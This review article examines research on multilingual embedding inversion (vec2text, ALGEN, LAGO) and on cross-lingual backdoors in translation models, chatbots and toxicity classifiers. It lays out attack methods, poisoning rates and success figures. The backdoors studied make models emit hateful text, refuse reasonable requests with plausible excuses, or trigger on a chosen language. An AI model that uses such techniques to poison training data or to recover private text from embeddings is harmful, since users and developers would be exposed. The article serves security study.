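The researchers conclude that shared script and family are "necessary contributors" to the improvement, and that the amount of data isn't decisive. The control pairs don't support this, because Gujarati gained as much from Kazakh as from Hindi, and Hindi gained as much from Turkish as from its own relatives.

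The attack recovered Kazakh text less well when Kazakh was paired with an unrelated language, but this may simply be because the attacker had less Kazakh to learn from. In the control pairs, the researchers cut both languages to the size of the smaller dataset. This removed 400,000 of the million texts in both Kazakh and Turkish, but none from the Indo-Aryan languages.

The evidence that script matters is better. Arabic gained more from Urdu than from its relative Hebrew, even though Urdu supplied fewer texts. Urdu gained 25 points from Arabic and at most eight from any other partner. Urdu has borrowed many words from Arabic and writes them in much the same way, so these gains make sense. Arabic also supplied a million texts, compared with 600,000 from the other partners, which may explain part of the difference.

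Punjabi's jump from 0 to 52.9 exaggerates how much Gujarati helped. The Punjabi base model already scored 31.1, about as high as German after all its corrections. The corrector then lowered the score to 0, producing texts of 21 words when the originals averaged 11, with almost no word right. An attacker who noticed this could keep the first guess, so Gujarati's contribution is better measured from 31.1 than from 0.

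The Kazakh–Urdu pair failed in the same way. The base model scored 24.8 in Kazakh and 22.6 in Urdu, but after the corrector both scores were practically zero, again with outputs of 21 words. The failure more likely came from a fault in the corrector's training than from the dissimilarity of the languages, and a second run might have succeeded. Chen, Biswas and colleagues suggest that models trained on such dissimilar pairs are "more robust" against inversion, but the model under attack was ME5 every time, and only the attacker's model had changed. Inversion also worked for both languages when they were paired with other unrelated languages.

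### Are multilingual embeddings easier to invert?

Both Aalborg studies describe multilingual embedding models as potentially more vulnerable than monolingual ones. In the four-language study, "mono" and "multi" refer to the attacker's model, and the victim is always ME5, so the results can't show whether multilingual victims are more vulnerable. An earlier version of that study, *Text Embedding Inversion Attacks on Multilingual Language Models* (2024), compares two victims in English, the multilingual ME5 and the English-only GTR. GTR was easier to invert.

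| Victim, English text | BLEU, first guess | BLEU, after 50 steps | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR (monolingual) | 27.2 | 92.4 | 82% |
| ME5 (multilingual) | 28.8 | 80.9 | 35% |

The test texts came from the same collection of questions and answers as the attacker's texts. When the test texts came from MTG instead, BLEU dropped to 36 for GTR and 21 for ME5, so GTR was still the easier target. However, the comparison may favour the attack on GTR, because GTR and the attacker's model were both built on T5.

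The twenty-language study found the opposite in three other languages, where BLEU after 50 steps was higher for the multilingual victim than for the monolingual one. The scores were 31.4 versus 15.5 in German, 18.8 versus 10.6 in Hebrew, and 17.5 versus 6.0 in Chinese.

The German comparison is seriously flawed because the "monolingual" victim was again GTR, which Chen, Biswas and colleagues themselves list as an English-only model. GTR's embeddings probably contain less information about German text than a multilingual model's, which would make the text harder to recover whether or not multilingual models are more vulnerable.

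Hebrew and Chinese had their own embedding models, AlephBERT and text2vec. These differ from ME5 in design, training data and number of languages, so the difference in results could have several causes. A fairer test would compare two models of the same design, one trained on a single language and the other on many.

Two other measurements provide weaker support than they appear to. Cosine similarities are higher for ME5 than for the monolingual models, but ME5 also gave the meaningless Punjabi output a similarity of 0.72, so a high value means less for this model. For Hebrew, the ROUGE scores are 3 for AlephBERT and 93 for ME5, while the scores for token F1, which also counts matching words, are 38 and 45. A difference that large probably comes from how the ROUGE program handled Hebrew letters.

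### Reconstructions in the wrong language

An attacker may not have an inversion model for the right language. The earlier version of the four-language study tested this case by applying each model trained on one language to embeddings of text in the other three. The models tended to produce text in the language they were trained on, so an English model turned French embeddings into English sentences.

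The researchers translated the output into the language of the original text and scored it again, so that meaning recovered in the wrong language would count. For the English attack model, this raised BLEU from 4.6 to 12.4 on French, from 4.3 to 12.4 on Spanish, and from 5.6 to 6.7 on German. These scores are still far below the 70 to 80 that attack models reached in their own language.

An attack with a low average score can still cause serious leaks. In one case, an attack model trained on German received the embedding of an English sentence about Donald Trump asking the acting FBI director, Andrew McCabe, about his vote in 2016. The output was in clumsy German with a wrong preposition, but it included both names, the FBI and the year.

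In a French example from *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025), the original text was "un composé organique qui ne contient que du carbone", which means "an organic compound that contains only carbon". The attack produced "a chemical compound composed of carbon".

The nine-word original and the six-word reconstruction have no words in common. "Carbon" doesn't match "carbone", nor "composed" "composé", so token F1, BLEU and ROUGE are all zero. Yet anyone who reads the English sentence learns that the text was about a carbon compound.

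Translated back into French, the output becomes "un composé chimique composé de carbone". Three of its six words, "un", "composé" and "carbone", now match the original. The second "composé" doesn't count because the original has only one. The matches make up half the words in the reconstruction and a third of those in the original, so token F1 rises from 0 to 40%, even though the attacker has learned nothing more.

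English output may even help an attacker who can't read French, as Chen, Xu and Bjerva point out. Such clear cases aren't typical, however. In their cross-lingual tests, translation raised the average Rouge-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, by at most 4.5 points, and in a few tests it lowered the score slightly. Some reconstructions may still have conveyed the meaning in different words, which none of these scores would detect.

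#### Predicting the output language

Chen, Biswas and colleagues tried to predict which language a reconstruction would be in. They ran language identification programs on each line and each word of the output and recorded the probability of each language. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate those probabilities from facts about the attack. These included the attacker's training languages, the language of the stolen text, and whether these languages matched in family, script, writing direction and word order.

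Predictions were generally better with these linguistic features than with the cosine similarity. The researchers infer that language confusion is predictable, and that attackers could exploit this. The predictions may be less impressive than they seem, because a model trained only on German will often write German, and the training language was one of the forest's inputs. Each pair of languages also appeared at three stages of the attack. Unless the researchers kept those three together when they set aside 20% of the cases for testing, the forest was trained on cases very similar to the ones it was tested on.

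They also didn't use the predictions to improve an attack. Their evidence that attackers could benefit is that training on pairs of languages gave higher scores, but those higher scores could have other causes.

A follow-up, *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024), introduces a measure called language confusion entropy and compares it with BLEU in inversion attacks on ME5. In its basic form, entropy would be zero if all the output were in one language and would rise as the output became more mixed. It would also be zero for a model that always wrote in the same wrong language, so it needs to be read alongside other scores.

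### Attacks that need fewer leaked texts

Vec2text usually needs the victim model's embeddings for millions of texts. A service might notice that many queries, and an attacker targeting a small language may not have millions of texts to send. ALGEN avoids this by training on embeddings from the attacker's own model, then converting the stolen embeddings to match them.

1. The attacker trains a text generator on 150,000 public sentences and their embeddings from his own model. This doesn't involve the victim model.
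2. He obtains a small number of texts together with their embeddings from the victim model, and computes his own model's embeddings for the same texts.
3. He calculates a conversion from the victim's embeddings to his own.
4. He applies it to the stolen embeddings and passes the results to his generator, which writes the text.

The conversion is a matrix W, a grid of numbers that multiplies one embedding to produce another. The attacker chooses the W that makes this sum as small as possible:

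Σ_i ‖ e_A^i − e_V^i W ‖²

Here i runs over the leaked texts, e_V^i is the victim model's embedding of text i, and e_A^i is the attacker's embedding of the same text. The double bars give the length of the difference between the attacker's embedding and the converted one. This is ordinary linear regression, and its solution is a single formula:

W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

E_V and E_A contain all the leaked texts' embeddings, one per row. The symbol ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. If there are fewer leaked texts than numbers in an embedding, many matrices fit the data perfectly and the ordinary inverse doesn't exist. A generalised inverse then gives the matrix with the smallest entries overall. Even 1,000 texts are too few for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, whose embeddings have 1,536 numbers.

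A linear conversion can work because different embedding models arrange texts in similar ways. Two sentences that are close together in one model are usually close together in another, so stretching and rotating one model's embeddings can make them roughly match the other's.

With 1,000 leaked English texts, Chen, Xu and Bjerva reached a Rouge-L score of 41.5 against text-embedding-ada-002 and 45.8 against T5, while vec2text scored below 20 with the same amount of data. Thirty texts were enough for a score above 20. They describe an attack with a single leaked text, which scored about 10, as partially successful, but random embeddings scored 7. Training the generator took three hours on one GPU.

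The results in other languages come from a different dataset. Each language has a separate generator, and the attack again uses 1,000 leaked texts. The "own model" column gives the score when the generator receives the attacker's own embeddings without conversion, which is roughly the best score the attack could reach.

| Language | Own model | T5 | mT5 | ada-002 | ada-002, English generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
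| English | 54.5 | 29.3 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| French | 52.8 | 31.0 | 24.6 | 22.7 | 11.6 |
| German | 24.8 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| Spanish | 54.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 11.4 |

French and Spanish text is about as easy to recover as English when the attacker has a generator for that language. Using the English generator instead roughly halves the score. German text was much harder to recover, probably because the attacker's German generator was weak, since it did badly even on the attacker's own embeddings. In the four-language study, which used a different attack, German was considerably easier to recover than English.

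Chen, Xu and Bjerva also checked how many names, dates and numbers the attack recovered, but only in English. The F1 score for these items was between 20% and 24%, depending on the victim model, and the attack recovered organisation names more reliably than dates.

#### Using similar languages

ALGEN calculates a separate conversion for each language. *LAGO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates the conversions together, on the assumption that similar languages need similar ones. It first draws a graph in which each language is a point, and links two languages if the distance between them is below a threshold. *LAGO* tries one distance based on vocabulary and another based on syntax. In its syntax example, the distance is 0.46 between English and French, 0.51 between English and Italian, and 0.55 between French and Italian, so a threshold of 0.47 would link only English and French.

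One version of the attack then minimises

Σ_i ½ ( ‖E_A,i − E_V,i W_i‖² + λ‖W_i‖² )

on condition that no entry of W_i differs from the same entry of W_j by more than ε, for any two linked languages i and j. The first term is ALGEN's error for language i. The second keeps the numbers in W_i small, with λ setting how strongly, which helps when there are few leaked texts. If ε is very large, the condition has no effect and each language gets its own conversion, much as in ALGEN. A second version replaces the strict limit with a penalty that grows as linked languages' matrices move apart.

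Yu and colleagues tested English, German, French, Dutch, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. These are their Rouge-L scores for recovering French text with an English generator:

| Leaked texts per language | ALGEN | LAGO, strict limit | LAGO, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 11.6 |
| 300 | 10.2 | 12.3 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.1 | 12.5 | 12.3 |

The LAGO paper reports an improvement of 10–20% over ALGEN when data is scarce. For French, the better version of LAGO improves the score by 8% with 10 texts, 11% with 100, 20% with 300 and 3% with 1,000. These gains are relative, and the largest is only about two points in absolute terms.

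French scores of 10 to 12 are probably better than chance, since a similar attack scored only about 2 in a separate test with heavy noise in the embeddings. But they are low enough that many reconstructions must be poor or in the wrong language. Yu and colleagues report a score of only 6.7 for Dutch with 500 texts, using the syntax-based graph.

The small number of texts is also counted per language, so ten texts in each of seven languages add up to 70. ALGEN can use ten texts in one language without any in the others. LAGO would be most useful to an attacker who has a few texts in the target language and some in related languages. All seven test languages are Western European and use the Latin alphabet, so it is unclear whether an attacker with ten Punjabi texts and some Hindi ones would have the same advantage.

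## Backdoors that pass from one language to another

An attacker generally needs training text in the same language to reconstruct stolen text well. A backdoor attack can require less, because poisoned data in one language may also affect others. Researchers have measured this effect in machine translation, chatbots and a classifier of toxic comments. Average success rates in the unpoisoned languages range from about 1% to more than 99%.

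### Why a backdoor might transfer

A multilingual model splits text in every language into pieces from a single list, its vocabulary. A name such as "Einstein" becomes the same piece or pieces in English, Malay and Indonesian. If poisoned Malay examples teach the model to react oddly to those pieces, it may react the same way when they appear in other languages. This transfer depends on both languages spelling the trigger the same way, not on its meaning, so a backdoor triggered by a word in Tamil script can't pass to the word's English equivalent this way.

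Poisoned examples change parameters that the model uses for all its languages. Clean examples in the other languages push these parameters back towards normal behaviour, but they rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to train the model to ignore it.

A trigger may still work after translation if the model's representations are aligned across languages, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar internal vectors.

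Any transfer depends partly on shared parameters. A backdoor that needs exactly the same string of letters probably also depends on the shared vocabulary, whereas one that still works when its trigger is translated suggests that the model's representations of the two languages are aligned.

### From Malay–Javanese to Indonesian–English

Jun Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained one model to translate in all 30 directions between English, Indonesian, Javanese, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil. The 98.78 million sentence pairs in the training data were spread very unevenly, with 54 million for Indonesian–English and only 430,000 for Malay–Javanese.

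The researchers poisoned the Malay–Javanese data and looked for effects in Indonesian–English, which shares no language with that pair. Each attack was meant to make the model mistranslate one source word, such as translating the word for "tea" as "coffee". They planted eight such errors in the same model. To test each one, they took 100 Wikipedia sentences containing the trigger word and counted the translations that contained the attacker's word.

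The study reports a total of 1,024 poisoned sentence pairs, which is 0.001% of the whole corpus but 0.24% of the Malay–Javanese part. Even if each of the eight attacks used that many pairs, together they would make up 0.008% of the corpus. The study's claim of "less than 0.01%" is therefore correct for the whole corpus, but not for the language pair that was poisoned.

Jun Wang and colleagues explain the transfer with the expression

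p(t | s, c, l)

A translation model gives each possible output word t a probability that depends on the source word s, its context c and a tag l that identifies the language. The context and the tag normally help the model choose a translation, because the same string can mean different things in different languages. Poisoned examples repeatedly pair one s with one wrong t. With enough of these examples, the model relies more on s and less on c and l, so the wrong word also appears in other languages.

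They compared three ways of poisoning the data. One inserts the trigger and the wrong word into random sentence pairs, with no regard for grammar. Another uses sentences that already contain the trigger and replaces only its translation, which leaves them looking natural. The last places whole Indonesian–English sentence pairs, with the error in them, in the Malay–Javanese data, where they look like the filing mistakes that are common in data collected from the web. These are the success rates, in percent, for a model trained from scratch:

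| Direction | Words inserted | Translation replaced | Misfiled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay to Javanese (poisoned) | 17.7 | 39.8 | 27.4 |
| Malay to English | 4.8 | 3.7 | 15.9 |
| Malay to Indonesian | 3.1 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Indonesian to Javanese | 22.1 | 34.3 | 16.7 |
| Indonesian to English (target) | 13.8 | 13.3 | 19.9 |

The study's headline 20% success rate comes from the misfiled sentences. In that version the model did see poisoned Indonesian–English text, though under the wrong label, so the pair was not strictly untouched. Misfiling also lowered the quality of Malay–Javanese translation from 16.0 to 11.2 BLEU, which a developer who checked that pair might notice. The other two methods left it about the same.

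Those two methods, which succeeded 13–14% of the time, are better evidence of transfer. Results were similar when the researchers started from an existing translation model instead of an untrained one. Even with these methods, the attacker supplied some of what the target pair needed, because the triggers were Indonesian words and most of the replacements were English.

Adding more poison made the attack stronger in Malay–Javanese but hardly changed it in Indonesian–English. The kind of word mattered more than the amount of poison. In a larger experiment with 4,096 poisoned pairs, the Indonesian–English attack succeeded 19% of the time for nouns that Malay and Indonesian share and 32% for nouns that exist only in Indonesian. For adjectives, the rates were 11% and 19%. Shared words have more clean examples in the data, which reinforce the correct translation. Numbers were the hardest to corrupt,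 with success rates of 3% or less, because the model was trained on so many examples of copying them.

Attack success also depends on how the developer samples the training data. Translation developers often sample small datasets more than their size warrants, so that rare languages aren't underrepresented. When the researchers sampled all language pairs equally often, attack success rose in Malay–Javanese, but in Indonesian–English it was lower than with any other sampling method they tried.

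Shared vocabulary accounts for most of the transfer in this study, and an experiment with Tamil shows how much depended on spelling. The researchers added triggers in Tamil script to the Tamil–Javanese data. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on that language pair and about 62% of the time from Tamil into English or Indonesian, but never from English into Indonesian. The model had learned to mistranslate certain Tamil strings, but not English words with the same meaning.

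### Translated triggers in chatbots

He and colleagues tested whether a trigger still works after translation. They mainly used the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. They fine-tuned it on instructions in English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese, with 5,000 examples per language and 60,000 in all. Poisoning 20% of one language therefore altered 1,000 examples, or 1.7% of the total.

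The trigger was a short, harmless remark at the end of the instruction. The attacker aimed to make the model either reply with a fixed hateful sentence, refuse a reasonable request with a plausible excuse, or begin its answer with the name of a defunct company. In one version of the refusal attack, the excuse was always in English, and in another it had to be in the user's language. The researchers tested 300 instructions in each language, with the trigger translated to match.

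When one language was poisoned to produce the hateful sentence, the attack worked more than 99% of the time in that language. It transferred most strongly to other languages from Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese. Poisoning Chinese, for instance, produced the hateful sentence in more than half of the English and Vietnamese tests.

Poisoning two languages worked much better. With 20% of the Portuguese and 20% of the Vietnamese examples altered, or 3.3% of all the data, the attack's average success rate was 71.3%. That average almost certainly includes the two poisoned languages, because the study's averages for another pair do. If both were close to 100%, the other ten languages averaged about 66%. The attack tended to work either nearly every time in a language or poorly. Success exceeded 98% in five of the ten (English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese), so the other five can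 have averaged only about a third.

The study gives full results by language for another pair, Spanish and Indonesian, and they suggest which languages a backdoor can pass to. Five of the twelve languages (German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai) were not part of BLOOM's pre-training data, so the model had seen little of them before fine-tuning. The table gives average success rates, in percent, calculated from these results by language.

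| Attacker's aim | All 12 languages | 5 untouched languages in pre-training | 5 untouched languages not in pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful sentence | 61.6 | 96.4 | 11.5 |
| Refusal in English | 74.7 | 99.6 | 39.8 |
| Refusal in the user's language | 57.4 | 85.3 | 12.7 |
| Company name | 58.5 | 99.1 | 1.2 |

Differences in script can't explain this split, because the hateful sentence appeared in 92% of the Chinese tests and none of the German ones, although German shares an alphabet with Spanish and Indonesian. This is good evidence for aligned representations, since BLOOM's pre-training data included Chinese and Spanish but not German. With results this uneven, an average over twelve languages describes hardly any of them.

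Russian and Japanese complicate this, because they were among the best languages to poison even though BLOOM hadn't been pre-trained on them. Perhaps a model that can't yet interpret a Russian remark learns a cruder rule from it, such as reacting to any short closing sentence, which would spread easily to other languages. The study doesn't test this.

He and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence for alignment. They plotted the model's internal vectors at the end of each instruction and found that inputs on which the backdoor had transferred lay closer to the poisoned ones than inputs on which it had failed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model uses that vector to choose the first word of its reply. Inputs that lead to the same reply would therefore have similar vectors regardless of how the backdoor transferred.

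#### The language of the reply

Success was lower when the refusal had to be in the user's language. The model then had to recognise the translated trigger and also write an excuse in a language in which it had never been trained to write one. Part of the gap is due to scoring, because a refusal in any other language counted as a failure even though the user was still refused.

When He and colleagues left the trigger in English for every language, the average success rate exceeded 95% for the hateful sentence, the English refusal and the company name, about 35 percentage points higher than with translated triggers. But when the model was supposed to refuse in the user's language, it did so in only about 10% of the tests. It mostly refused in Spanish or Indonesian, the two languages of the poisoned examples. With a translated trigger, more than 90% of the refusals were in the user's language.

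Scoring also affects the comparison between models. In the same experiment with Gemma, an English-centric model from Google, success averaged about 95% for three of the aims. Llama 3, a similar model from Meta, stayed below 12% for the hateful sentence and the English refusal. Llama 3 often produced the hateful sentence or the refusal in the user's language, but the scoring counted only English replies. Including the other replies raised its score considerably, though it was still lower than the other models' scores.

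#### Smaller doses and subtler triggers

The attack still had an effect when only 5% of the Spanish and Indonesian examples, or 0.8% of all the data, were poisoned. Its average success rate was then above 65% for English refusals and above 40% for the hateful sentence. Raising the share of poisoned examples beyond 20% increased success only slightly.

A topic can also serve as the trigger, in place of a fixed remark. With sport as the trigger, the hateful sentence appeared in 78% of German tests, 45% of Korean and 37.5% of Thai, compared with 0%, 2% and 0.5% for the translated remark. News about sport is full of names that stay the same or similar in translation, which may have helped. The test instructions were also all translated from one English collection, so they were more alike than real questions about sport in eleven languages would be.

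#### GPT-4o and the figure of 26 languages

The highest rates come from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, two models that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune on their own data. He et al. fine-tuned each model on one language at a time, with 20% of the examples poisoned, and tested refusals in the user's language.

Averaged over the twelve languages, GPT-4o refused in 99.5% of tests when the poisoned data was in French and 99.7% when it was in Chinese. Results for the older GPT-3.5-turbo varied more. Poisoned data in Chinese gave an average of 88.7%, but the backdoor from Thai data worked in other languages only 3.7% of the time, compared with 95.0% in GPT-4o.

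These figures aren't directly comparable with the BLOOM results, where the poisoned examples from one language made up 1.7% of all the fine-tuning data. Here they made up 20%, because the model was fine-tuned on only one language. It also saw no clean examples in other languages during fine-tuning, which might have weakened the backdoor. A company that fine-tunes a model on one language could well be in this position, but a developer who trains on many languages would not.

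The study's summary also reports an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages. In that test, the instruction and the trigger stayed in French or Chinese, the language of the poisoned examples, and only the language requested for the reply changed. GPT-4o refused in nearly every case. Its lowest refusal rates were in Yoruba, at 95.7% with French poisoned examples and 88.7% with Chinese ones. The test shows that the model could write the refusal in 26 languages, but the evidence that it recognised the trigger in other languages covers only twelve languages.

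That narrower evidence is still strong. Replacing the remark with paraphrases, such as one about being intrigued by the topic, left the attack's success rate above 95%, so the model wasn't relying on exact wording. A control with an unrelated closing remark would show whether the model was responding to the remark's meaning or to any extra sentence.

### One trigger string in a toxicity classifier

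Beniwal and colleagues found much less transfer in two of the three models they tested. The models rated the toxicity of texts on a four-level scale, and the backdoor made them label harmless sentences as toxic. On a real platform, an attack like this could get ordinary comments removed. The languages were English, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and the main trigger in every language was the string "cf".

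The poisoning rate was 3.3%, probably as a share of all the data. The main text doesn't define the base, but with equal amounts of data in six languages, 20% of one language's data is 3.3% of the total.

Each model has 36 success rates, one for each pairing of six poisoned languages with six test languages. The reported averages include the six pairings in which the poisoned and test languages are the same. Those pairings don't measure transfer, and leaving them out changes the results considerably.

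| Model | Reported average (%) | Poisoned language only (%) | Other five languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 71.6 | 97.5 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 | 55.6 | 10.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 13.5 | 74.8 | 1.2 |

In Aya, a model Cohere built for multilingual use, the backdoor hardly transferred. Of the 30 combinations of different languages, only German to Portuguese exceeded 2%, at 12.4%. The planting itself had worked, since poison in German succeeded 94.2% of the time in German. In Llama, the backdoor was fairly weak even in the poisoned language, which partly explains its low transfer.

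Gemma's results contain an equally sharp contrast that the average doesn't show. Each row of this table shows a separate poisoned model, and the figures are success rates in percent.

| Poisoned language | English | German | Spanish | Italian | Portuguese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4 | 99.6 | 97.4 | 82.8 | 99.8 | 92.6 |
| German | 46.8 | 100 | 76.2 | 48.4 | 98.0 | 53.4 |
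| Spanish | 98.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 80.4 | 100 | 92.6 |
| Italian | 97.8 | 100 | 24.6 | 99.4 | 95.4 | 90.0 |
| Portuguese | 86.2 | 99.4 | 35.8 | 28.2 | 100 | 64.0 |
| Hindi | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 86.6 |

Poison in English or Spanish spread to almost every other language, including Hindi, but poison in Hindi did not spread. Perhaps the model learned to react to Latin letters in the middle of Devanagari text, which an English sentence can't reproduce. In Llama, however, poison in Hindi did spread, reaching 36.4% in German and 25% in Portuguese, so nothing about Hindi itself prevents it. The table also gives only one figure per combination and doesn't show how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

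Backdoors didn't reliably pass more easily between closely related languages. A backdoor planted through Portuguese worked 99.4% of the time in German but only 35.8% of the time in Spanish, a much closer relative. Beniwal and colleagues report that Romance languages had the highest overall success rate, at 23.8%, compared with 21.5% for Hindi and 14.9% for the Germanic languages. But their main table, averaged over the three models by poisoned language, gives 39% for the Germanic languages, 37% for the Romance languages and 18% for Hindi. The reported percentages may include experiments that aren't in the table.

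A model's accuracy in a language seems to predict how well backdoors transfer to it better than the language's family does. In all three models, transferred backdoors worked best in German and Portuguese, the two languages that each model classified least accurately on clean text. A model may be easier to push towards a wrong label when it has low confidence in the right one. With only six languages, this pattern could be a coincidence, but if it holds more widely, speakers of poorly supported languages would be the most exposed to backdoors from poisoned data in other languages.

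The backdoors were not always well hidden. When Spanish was the poisoned language, Llama's accuracy on clean Spanish text was 49.9%, compared with 65.5% to 67.4% when another language was poisoned. Someone who checked the Spanish results would have reason to investigate.

When "cf" was spelled in Devanagari, the average success rate changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers conclude that transfer doesn't depend on script. But the new string was still identical in every language, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn a trigger in an unfamiliar script and react to it in any language. He and colleagues, by contrast, showed that a model can connect different strings with the same meaning.

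### Why the results disagree

The studies of chatbots and toxicity differ in task, trigger, poisoning rate, model and training mix, so no single comparison between them isolates a cause, but some explanations are less likely than others.

The toxicity study's lower rates may be due to putting all the poison in one language. In BLOOM, poisoning two languages worked much better than poisoning one. Training on the trigger in both Spanish and Indonesian may teach a model to respond to it regardless of language. The trigger can't be the reason for the lower rates, because an identical string should transfer more easily than a translated sentence, as He and colleagues confirmed when they left their trigger in English. The amount of poison doesn't explain them either. If 3.3% is a share of all the data, it equals the amount in the two-language attacks on BLOOM and is twice the amount in the one-language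 attacks.

Whether a backdoor passes to another language probably depends on the task. In the chatbot attacks, the model had to produce a refusal or a stock sentence unlike its normal answers, and the same response can be used for any request in any language. In the toxicity attack, it had to choose a wrong label that it also used correctly for other texts. Clean examples taught it when that label was appropriate, which may have kept the backdoor narrower. Neither study varied only the task, so this is only a plausible explanation.

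Susceptibility clearly depends on the model. Beniwal and colleagues used the same trigger and poisoning rate on all three of their models and got averages from 1% to 66%. In the chatbot study, Gemma was also highly susceptible and Llama 3 was less so, even after allowing for the language of its replies. It is unclear why some models are more susceptible than others.

He and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they connect languages better. In their experiments, average attack success rose with the size of BLOOM, and for refusals in the user's language the largest version scored almost twice as high as the smallest. GPT-4o was also more vulnerable than GPT-3.5-turbo. Llama 3 and Aya don't fit this pattern. Llama 3 beat Gemma on public tests of ability but was harder to attack, and Aya handled the toxicity task in all six languages about as accurately as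 Gemma yet showed almost no transfer.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed attacks on fine-tuning and reran some of them under common conditions. They report that cross-lingual transfer "fails entirely" in their tests on models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. That is consistent with larger models being more vulnerable. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, did show some transfer, and Aya has 8 billion.

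The near-perfect rates for GPT-4o therefore don't reliably predict the rates for other models. They come from one commercial model from 2024, fine-tuned on one language with a fifth of the examples poisoned. A developer who wants to know whether poisoned Vietnamese training data would affect English users has to test the specific model and training mix.

### When the language is the trigger

In the attacks described so far, the attacker wants the backdoor to work in as many languages as possible. In other attacks, the choice of language triggers the backdoor.

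#### A sequence of languages

*CL-Attack* uses a fixed order of languages within one text as its trigger. The main version has a passage in Chinese, then one in English, then one in German. To make a poisoned example, the researchers divide an ordinary text into parts, translate each part into the required language and change the answer. The text keeps its meaning and contains no odd words.

The attacks targeted Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and two versions of Qwen2 (7 billion and 1.5 billion), each fine-tuned on 4,000 examples with 5% of all the data poisoned. The three tasks were judging English film reviews, predicting the star ratings of product reviews in several languages, and answering questions in several languages.

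| Model | Film reviews (%) | Product ratings (%) | Question answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 | 100 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |

A rare word, a fixed sentence and a biblical writing style each worked as triggers only 31–32% of the time on question answering with Qwen2 7B. The attack on Llama 3 also worked with three other language patterns (Spanish–English–Spanish, Chinese–Spanish and German–Chinese), succeeding at least 98% of the time with each.

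The model had evidently learned the particular sequence of three languages. When the researchers used a different translation program, which changed the wording of the triggered texts, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Success fell to 0% when they replaced one of the languages, removed one, or swapped the order of two.

Those zeros are surprising because each clean training example was in a single language, so a simpler rule, "misbehave whenever languages are mixed", would have fitted the training data just as well. It would be useful to know whether other models also learn the narrow rule, since people who mix languages every day would trigger a backdoor based on the simpler one.

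#### A single language

Zihan Wang and colleagues use the language of the whole input as the trigger. In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker translates 5% of the training examples for a particular task into the trigger language and changes their answers.

The experiments tested German, French, Arabic, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese as triggers in two tasks, sorting news and judging film reviews. The models attacked were Llama 3.1 8B and mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google. Attack success rates ranged from 96.2% to 99.9%, and accuracy on English text stayed within about one percentage point of a clean model's. With Portuguese as the trigger, Llama misjudged 99.88% of Portuguese film reviews, while its accuracy on English ones fell from 96.43% to 96.32%.

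They also tested text generation on four models, with German, French and Italian as triggers. The attacker wanted the model to produce either an insulting statement about speakers of the trigger language or a fixed wrong answer. On a set of common-sense questions, the attack succeeded 85–99% of the time. On school science questions, the success rate varied much more and was only 26–63% for GLM-4, a Chinese model.

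The backdoor also worked less often on tasks other than the one used to plant it. A version of Llama trained to misbehave on French common-sense questions did so on 96.6% of such questions, compared with 74.1% of science questions, 63.0% of mathematics questions and 5.8% of questions about everyday physical objects. This weakens the attack if the attacker doesn't know what people will ask.

The improved version, called BadLingual, tries to remove that limit. The attacker first trains the model on 100 everyday sentences in the trigger language, all paired with the malicious answer. He then searches for wordings in that language to which the model still responds normally, and trains it to misbehave on those too. Across six tasks, the simpler attack had an average success rate of 37.6%, and the improved one raised success by up to 37.35 percentage points. The gain could be much smaller, as for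 Llama with German as the trigger, where the average rose from 51.4% to 55.8% and success increased on four tasks but fell on two.

Zihan Wang and colleagues claim that the backdoor affects only speakers of the chosen language, but their evidence is incomplete. They measured normal performance on English text. A German backdoor that stays inactive in English might still activate in Dutch or French, especially if the model has seen clean examples only in English and has learned to react to any other language. Clean inputs set off the backdoor less than 2% of the time in nearly every experiment, but the rate reached 40.5% in one that used German as the trigger and a DeepSeek model.

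These attacks differ from backdoors whose only effect is to make a model switch languages when it sees a trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models with such backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. For research, their developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training.

#### Why English tests can't find them

A tester working in English may find an ordinary backdoor, since the trigger might appear in the test data or in a systematic search for suspicious words. If the trigger is the German language itself, no English input contains it, so testing in English cannot reveal the backdoor. For the same reason, the clean accuracy of 96.32% in the Portuguese example does not reveal that the model mislabels nearly every Portuguese review.

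A trigger word is hard to guess, but if the trigger is the German language itself, a few dozen ordinary German questions should be enough to expose an attack that works most of the time. The attacker is relying entirely on nobody testing the model in German, so a backdoor like this is more likely to go undetected in languages that are tested less.

A trigger made of a sequence of languages is harder to find. Testing each language separately doesn't help, because text in one language is not supposed to set off the backdoor. Twelve languages give 132 ordered pairs and 1,452 sequences of three, including those that return to an earlier language, such as Spanish–English–Spanish. A developer could test all of these automatically on a simple task, but would first have to suspect this kind of trigger.

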